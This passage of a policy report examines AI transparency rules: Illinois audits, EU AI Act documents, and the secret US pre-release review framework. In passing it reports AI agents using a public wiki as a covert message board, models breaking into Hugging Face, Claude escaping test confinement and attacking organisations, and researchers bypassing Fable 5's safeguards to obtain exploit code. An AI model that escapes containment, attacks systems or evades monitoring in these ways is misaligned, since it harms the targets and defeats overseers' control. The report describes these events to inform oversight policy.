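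To keep the auditor independent, SB 315 prohibits the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company can impose tight security, for instance by forbidding copies or requiring the auditor to read the material on company premises.

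In the report, the auditor must explain whether the company has substantially complied with the requirements, describe any material departures from them and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have helped with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by checking which safeguards the company applied and how it had interpreted the disputed rule before the complaint. The Illinois General Assembly asked for an audit of compliance, so the auditor would not have to judge whether the rule was strict enough, and a company with a weak policy can pass by following it.

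Illinois officials will not normally see everything the auditor sees. The company sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and if they ask to see the auditor's report, the company may redact that too. The auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, may therefore be the only outsider who reads the full text. The state's public records law also exempts from disclosure the auditor's notes and any unredacted report that officials obtain.

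The framework duty in Illinois also starts in 2028, but the law sets no later date for the reports on new models or the incident reports, so those duties presumably begin with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires large developers to make their risk summaries for new models machine-readable, which will make it easier for outsiders to compare companies.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

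Companies have partly accepted the state model. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three similar laws as the foundation for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Companies release the same models nationwide and post their frameworks publicly online, so people in the other 47 states can use those frameworks too.

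According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the federal government actively opposes states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it is concerned that too much regulation would slow development. The advisory firm KPMG (2026) warned in August that state AI laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's national policy framework for AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the federal government would have to persuade a court that a state had exceeded its powers or that existing federal law took precedence.

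Congress could override the states directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill to do so on 4 June 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

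The draft would still require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The effect on readers of those disclosures would depend on whether the federal version kept state requirements such as the duty to justify redactions and the Illinois audit. Neither representative has formally introduced the draft, called the Great American AI Act, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), so the state laws stand for now.

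The states have prepared for a federal law in different ways. California can let a company follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if that standard is at least as strict as the state's own. New York can do the same, but the company must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

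SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract required the developer to keep information about a model secret, California could not require the developer to publish it.

Pritzker argued for state action when he signed the Illinois law. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, but many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry, the Daily Herald reported.

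## European Union rules: full documents for the regulator, summaries for the public

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks but, unlike the state laws, does not require them to publish their risk policies. Most of the leading American developers have agreed to give complete copies to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The public gets a summary, and only when a condition in a voluntary code applies.

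### Which developers have duties on systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm in the EU market from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up exempt from most of SB 53 could face the full set of duties in Europe. The rules also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

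Providers of these models must test them, reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act does not require providers to publish a risk policy.

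### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission released on 10 July 2025, fills in the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. The experts expected about 5 to 15 companies to need that chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update that threshold.

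Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A company that does not follow it must demonstrate compliance another way (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

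By September 2026, the Commission had listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek is not on the list.

IBM and Mistral AI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, although neither had published a qualifying risk policy when METR compiled its list. Each has promised to give the AI Office a complete policy if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, so the regulator could hold a policy that the public has never seen.

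### What a company sends to the AI Office

Suppose a company that has signed the code plans to release its first model with systemic risk on 1 June. The steps below follow the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The company starts with its AI risk policy, which the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. It must define measurable levels of risk, explain which risks it would accept and describe the safeguards it would need at each level. It must also estimate when one of its models will first exceed the highest level its models have reached so far. Managers must approve the framework by 18 May, two weeks before the release, or within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission about the model, whichever comes first. The company must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

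The next document is a Model Report, which resembles a system card but must contain more. The company has to justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and describe what would make that conclusion wrong. The report must include all the test results that help explain the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company also has to describe its security measures and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

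The report is due by the release on 1 June. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one by 22 June, 15 business days after the release. The company must normally update the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable.

The company can redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it. The European regulator could therefore also get an incomplete text if an American developer holds classified information.

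| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the code requires the company to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text | Summary, under a condition |
| Model Report | Full text, apart from redactions that national security laws require | Summary, under the same condition |
| Serious incident report | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | Full records on request | Nothing |

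The code covers more incidents than SB 53 does. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves its model, including the theft of the model's weights, even if nobody is hurt.

### What the public receives

Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The code does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgment. It could argue that publication would add nothing because the AI Office already has the full text. A critic could answer that outside researchers sometimes find mistakes that a company and its regulator have missed. The AI Office can monitor compliance with the code, so it could agree with the critic and press the company for a summary.

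Even when a summary is necessary, the company can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would make its safeguards or security less effective. Unlike SB 53, the EU rules do not require the company to mark what it left out or explain why. A published Model Report must still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms.

The company can skip the summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also compare the new model with some models released before the code. If a new model has no published summary, readers therefore can't tell whether the company used this exception, decided publication was unnecessary or ignored the code.

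Companies that follow the code's transparency chapter keep technical documentation for the AI Office and for businesses that build on their models, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes public release as only a recommendation.

Several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish risk policies and system cards that could serve as summaries. Most of these policies are older than the code. The code doesn't require a company to label a document as its European summary, so it is hard to tell whether the EU rules prompted any particular publication. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework regardless of the EU rules, and Europeans can read it online.

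Independent testers may tell the public more. Signatories promise to give enough of them free access to their most capable released models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. If the testers follow certain rules, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the testers' access does not include the framework or the Model Report.

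### What officials must keep confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act governs what officials may do with the documents they receive, and the code confirms that it applies to everything companies send under the safety chapter. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect, in particular:

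- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The protection for trade secrets does not cover the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78 also leaves officials free to issue warnings and exchange information with one another. They can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU, such as an American agency, if an agreement guarantees that it will stay confidential.

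Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the article for setting a high bar for regulators while letting companies claim trade secrecy with little evidence. This is a bigger problem when the AI Office requests new material than when it receives a framework or Model Report, which signatories have already agreed to hand over in full. The duty to delete data is more of a concern for historians and journalists, who may ask for a document years later and find it has been deleted.

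### How a citizen could ask for the documents

Regulation 1049/2001 is the EU's freedom of information law. Any EU citizen, and any person or company based in a member state, can ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one that a company sent it. The requester doesn't have to give a reason.

The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request for documents. If it refuses, the requester has another 15 working days to ask it to reconsider. After a second refusal, the requester can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot order the Commission to release documents.

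Under the regulation, the Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, however strong the public's interest in it. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. When an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission has to release the rest.

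Before deciding whether to release a company's document, the Commission must consult the company unless the answer is already clear. The company can object but has no veto.

Court rulings about other industries suggest how a dispute over a Model Report might go. In a 2010 case about the glassmaker Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could presume, without examining each document separately, that releasing its files on a state aid review would harm the review. In 2020, however, the court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report on a drug for muscular dystrophy. The manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it.

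A Model Report resembles that clinical study report in that a company submits each to show that a product's risks are acceptable. A requester could therefore argue that the company must point to particular passages and explain how disclosing each one would cause harm. The argument would be much weaker if the AI Office were investigating the company, because the Commission could then rely on the exception for investigations.

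An overriding public interest is hard to prove because EU courts expect a requester to explain why the particular document matters, and a general appeal to transparency is rarely enough. A requester might do better by asking for the part of a framework that describes when the company would withhold a model, because that part is much less sensitive than the security measures.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

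The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Companies have another year for models already on the market when the duties began, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a late amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but kept the 2026 start date for enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Cornelißen (2026) confirms in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that these powers took effect on schedule.

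Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Commission can demand a company's documents, and that the AI Office can test a model itself if the documents are not enough. The Commission can request access to the source code for such a test. It can also restrict or recall a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. False or incomplete answers can also lead to a fine.

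The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. A Commission spokesperson said the requests covered safety, security, copyright and transparency.

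The Commission has been less forthcoming about incident reports. In September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed one after the company's agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but the Commission's spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

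Two more serious incidents led to further questions. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, made the requests public at a conference in Dublin in October.

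In November the Commission described its questions in more detail. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

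The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the experts are right, companies may be free to choose whether to tell the AI Office about some of the most alarming behaviour of their models.

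So far the public has learned about this work mainly from spokespeople, speeches and press reports, which describe the questions but not the companies' answers. The AI Office has also opened tools for people to submit complaints and for employees of AI companies to report violations, and it treats that information as confidential too.

### Objections from both sides

Some legislators and campaigners think the EU depends too heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

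In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to develop the ability to check these declarations, including test results and how much computing power a company has used.

The secrecy of the full documents makes that request more pressing. Outsiders who see only a summary cannot check a test result, so they have to trust the AI Office to do it. The office has the legal power to check, but its staff is small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Joana Soares, 2026) reported that 38 of its 145 employees worked on AI safety in July. The safety chapter's drafters had recommended 100. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the whole office, but the EU has to agree on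 the funding in its 2027 budget.

Meta made the best-known objection from industry. The company complained that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Following the code takes a lot of work, especially writing the detailed Model Reports and updating them regularly. The drafters accepted that the burden could be too heavy for some companies, so they let smaller ones write less detailed reports and wanted the computing threshold to keep pace with the technology. But most of this work goes into documents for the regulator. Once a company has written them, summarizing them for the public takes little extra work, so the burden is a better argument for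 simplifying the documents than for keeping them from the public.

Meta's conduct fits this distinction, since it has published a risk policy but refused to sign the code. The AI Act still applies to Meta. The AI Office can demand its documents, and Meta would have to show, without relying on the code, that it manages systemic risks well enough.

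## The unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models before release

The US government met its deadline of 1 August 2026 to complete a framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. It showed the framework to a selected group of companies and decided not to publish it. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice are public, although most of what companies file under them stays with the AI Office.

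### Earlier federal arrangements

The first federal reporting system also kept companies' reports private, but its rules were public, so developers could work out whether they had to report. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers had to give the Commerce Department the results of their safety tests and explain how they protected the models' weights.

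Anthropic and OpenAI separately agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, test major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, but voluntary testing continued.

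### Executive Order 14409, part by part

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June he signed a new order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), whose third section gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process.

For the first part, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* interprets the order as classifying both the threshold and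 the tests.

The order's definition depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although companies' own risk policies usually cover both dangers.

The second part is the voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to a covered model, and help them choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order does not classify the framework, but it also does not require anyone to publish it.

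Officials can have access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the company's confidential information and guard against theft by insiders. Under the order, this period is counted back from the date the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, although many news reports describe it as 30 days before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days after the government first receives a model.

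Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before everyone else so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A power company, for instance, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers have the same tool. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

The order bars using this section to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose review took longer than 30 days could not sue the government for breaking the order.

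### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

The government took much stronger action ten days later, on 12 June. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two models it had released on 9 June. Both models used the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

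The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China and does not publish them. Using one to bar every foreign national from a product was unprecedented.

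Most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that they could do them too. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

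The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nineteen days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, that it no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity.

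Outsiders cannot tell whether the government's reaction was excessive without seeing the order or a government account of the reasons for it. Anthropic's account makes it look excessive, since other available models could do the same things. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was safe, and officials may have had other evidence.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company instead began with a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because limiting access kept the best tools from developers and cyber defenders, among others. The government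 cleared a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

This request apparently came without a legal order, so OpenAI could have refused. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the company's choice was not really free, because OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which fits this argument because it suggests the company expected a refusal to delay the launch further.

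Both episodes happened before the framework was finished. Companies learned from them how officials might respond to a worrying launch, but not which models would cause concern or how long a review would last.

### Who has seen the framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

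Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House the next day. Those three developers attended, as did Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and other reports. Axios reported that day, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials also planned a public event later in August to promote the framework.

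### What has leaked

What the public knows about the contents comes from anonymous people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks.
- It does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.
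- Officials will keep models under review in high-security environments and log in detail who uses them.
- Employees will have limited access to a model during the review.
- Officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge.

Axios' sources found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. A developer would therefore have trouble judging whether these terms apply to its own model and would have to ask the government. The reported wording also seems broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capabilities.

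It is also unclear whose employees would lose access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took the passage to refer to the developer's staff. If so, the framework would limit a company's internal use of a powerful unreleased model, which no state law does. But the order lists insider risk among the conditions on the government's access, so the passage could equally refer to government employees.

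Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets the government test something close to what the public will use, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems reviewers find.

Several outlets confirmed the exemption for open models, including in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption may not last, since officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Nolan noted that the exemption keeps the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, out of the review. But a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer its model for review by the NSA anyway.

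### The administration's reasons

The White House has given no detailed public explanation for withholding the framework. It declined to comment when Axios first reported the decision and did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons.

The unnamed official who announced that the framework was complete made the clearest statement, telling Axios that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official claimed there that the government may keep the document private, but gave no reason for doing so.

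Mitchell, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, reported two further defences of keeping the framework unpublished, namely national security and that the document is still evolving. The second is weak because governments and companies often publish rules they expect to revise, as Anthropic does with its risk policy. Developers also have more reason to want the current version if the document keeps changing. Officials might reasonably worry that readers would mistake a published draft for a firm promise, but they could mark it as provisional.

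National security is a better reason for withholding at least parts of the text. The government later cited an exemption for classified information when it refused to release the framework to Protect Democracy, which has sued for it. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in August, when the official answered a question about secrecy by talking about unclassified material, and officials went over the framework with staff from several companies. They could not lawfully have discussed classified passages with anyone who lacked a security clearance. Either the companies saw less than the full document, or its classified parts are limited.

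### Objections from smaller developers

The simplest objection is that developers cannot follow rules they have not read. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. This would weaken the framework even by the government's own standards, since a voluntary process works only if developers take part.

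Many smaller companies may not need the framework yet, since Axios' sources expected it to leave out companies with less advanced systems. But a start-up that is catching up needs to know in advance when it will become subject to review, because a delay of several weeks could disrupt a planned launch or a customer deal. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

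Some developers of open models told Nolan they worried that customers might come to prefer closed models that they see as approved by the government. Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

The large companies have several advantages. Three of these companies helped shape the draft, and all those at the briefing can plan their launches around the rules. They can also advertise that a model has passed a federal review, while customers cannot find out what the review involved. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same basic complaint in September, when mainly large companies had seen the rules.

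The framework could also disadvantage the companies it covers, which may have to hold back a finished model for a month while their open competitors can release theirs at once. Nolan reported that some people expected the exemption to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Whether the large companies gain overall depends on how much customers value the government's approval, and it is too early to know.

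### Objections from Congress and campaigners

On the day of the August briefing, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its handling of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. But they pointed out that the executive branch gets its power over exports from Congress and argued that it must keep Congress fully informed about how it uses that power. They asked what standards officials apply to models and what laws they use to restrict them. According to MeriTalk, the senators wanted answers within 30 days and a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" based on legislation.

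The White House could share the framework with Congress without publishing it, since committees often receive confidential and classified documents. Yet Democrats were still pressing the White House about it two months later, Gold (2026) reported on 6 October in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. Members who cannot read the framework will find it hard to judge whether the voluntary system works or whether they should replace it with a law.

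The secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagined the administration giving an advanced model to the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. It also warned that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that officials have done either. But the public has not seen a list of trusted partners or the criteria for choosing them, so it might not find out if officials did.

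Some conservatives object too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under Biden. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

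The framework's effect on American allies is also unclear. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was uncertain whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with other governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models from American developers.

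### The September coalition letter

Twenty-eight organisations sent Trump a letter on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The other signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right, groups that disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI.

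The signatories wanted the government to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that there could be legitimate confidentiality or national security reasons to withhold some passages. They argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies could distort the market and let those companies influence their own regulation. They also wanted Congress to have full access while it works on AI legislation.

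The day after the letter, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The government does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

### Do secret tests require secret procedures?

Many critics accept that the government should keep its tests secret. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the score would no longer measure what the model can do. The tests might also reveal flaws in real software, or the NSA's own methods. Publishing the rules on how long a review lasts or who can appeal would cause neither problem.

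Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works."

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites decades of export controls on encryption and computer hardware as a precedent. Officials published the encryption key length or computing performance at which the controls applied, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept the government's assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes something similar for AI, with a public threshold of computing power or capability at which developers should expect a review, followed by classified tests.

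The table shows how far secrecy seems justified for each part of the process. Most of the proposals in the last column are De Mooy's.

| Part of the process | Possible harm from publication | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and detailed results | Developers could train for the tests, and attackers could learn new methods | The types of capability it tests |
| Threshold for review | A developer could keep a model just below it | A simple public measure that leads to a closer, classified check |
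| Storage of models under review | Thieves could learn how to steal the weights | The general security standard |
| Length and possible outcomes of a review | Little or none | The full rules, including what happens when time runs out |
| Choice of trusted partners | Attackers could target the organisations named | The criteria for choosing them |
| Decisions on individual models | Details could point attackers to a model's weaknesses | Yearly totals, and prompt notice of any restriction with its basis |

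The hardest decision is whether to publish the threshold. De Mooy concedes that a developer could avoid a published limit on computing power by training a model with slightly less, or by improving the model afterwards with methods that need little computing power. A threshold based on a more precise measure of hacking ability might be harder to avoid, but publishing it could reveal what the government considers dangerous.

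But secrecy does little to stop evasion in a voluntary system, because a developer that wants to avoid review can decline to take part. The large companies, whose models are most likely to qualify, have also heard the definition. If the government ever makes reviews compulsory, preventing evasion will become a stronger reason to keep the exact threshold secret.

The case for secrecy is stronger when it comes to how officials store the models. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers, and a thief would benefit from knowing where those systems are and who has access to them. The government could still publish a general promise to keep access logs, which Axios has already reported without describing particular buildings or networks.

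Publishing the rest of the process would show what ends a limited preview and what a company can do if officials refuse to clear its model. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI could tell either of these things during the company's 13-day preview. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum period, after which a company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The proposal would also give developers written reasons for any decision and a way to appeal to another authority.

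Officials may prefer not to commit themselves because AI is changing quickly and they want to be able to respond to unforeseen models. That is a reason to include an exception for emergencies, but not to keep the normal procedure from the public. The administration already disclosed much of that procedure in the June order.

The case for secrecy therefore applies to the tests, some security details and perhaps the exact threshold. The leaked descriptions suggest that the framework contains much more than these, so withholding all of it is probably not justified.

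### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make AI oversight more open. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced part of their draft Great American AI Act as a separate bill, the House *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to have independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also put a civilian agency in charge of federal oversight. Trahan told Nolan that this work should happen where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

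Senate negotiators were working on a stricter proposal in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. If it replaced laws such as SB 53 without an equivalent duty to publish, the public could lose access to documents it can see today.

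A separate Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, then released principles for AI regulation in October that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

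None of these proposals, as reported, would directly force the White House to publish its existing framework, and most would make companies disclose more. A law creating a new review process could still solve much of the problem, because Congress would have to write the main rules into a public statute, and agencies normally publish the detailed regulations that follow. Congress could also require the administration to disclose its reasons whenever it restricts a model, as the Center for American Progress recommends.

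None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Any not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

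## What governments publish about their own AI tests and AI use

The US and British governments test companies' AI models under voluntary agreements and publish some of the results. The White House reportedly halted the American reports in June 2026. They resumed within six weeks, but every report since has been about a Chinese model. Both governments also have rules for the AI their own staff use, and these are mostly public except where they concern defence and intelligence.

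### How CAISI tests models

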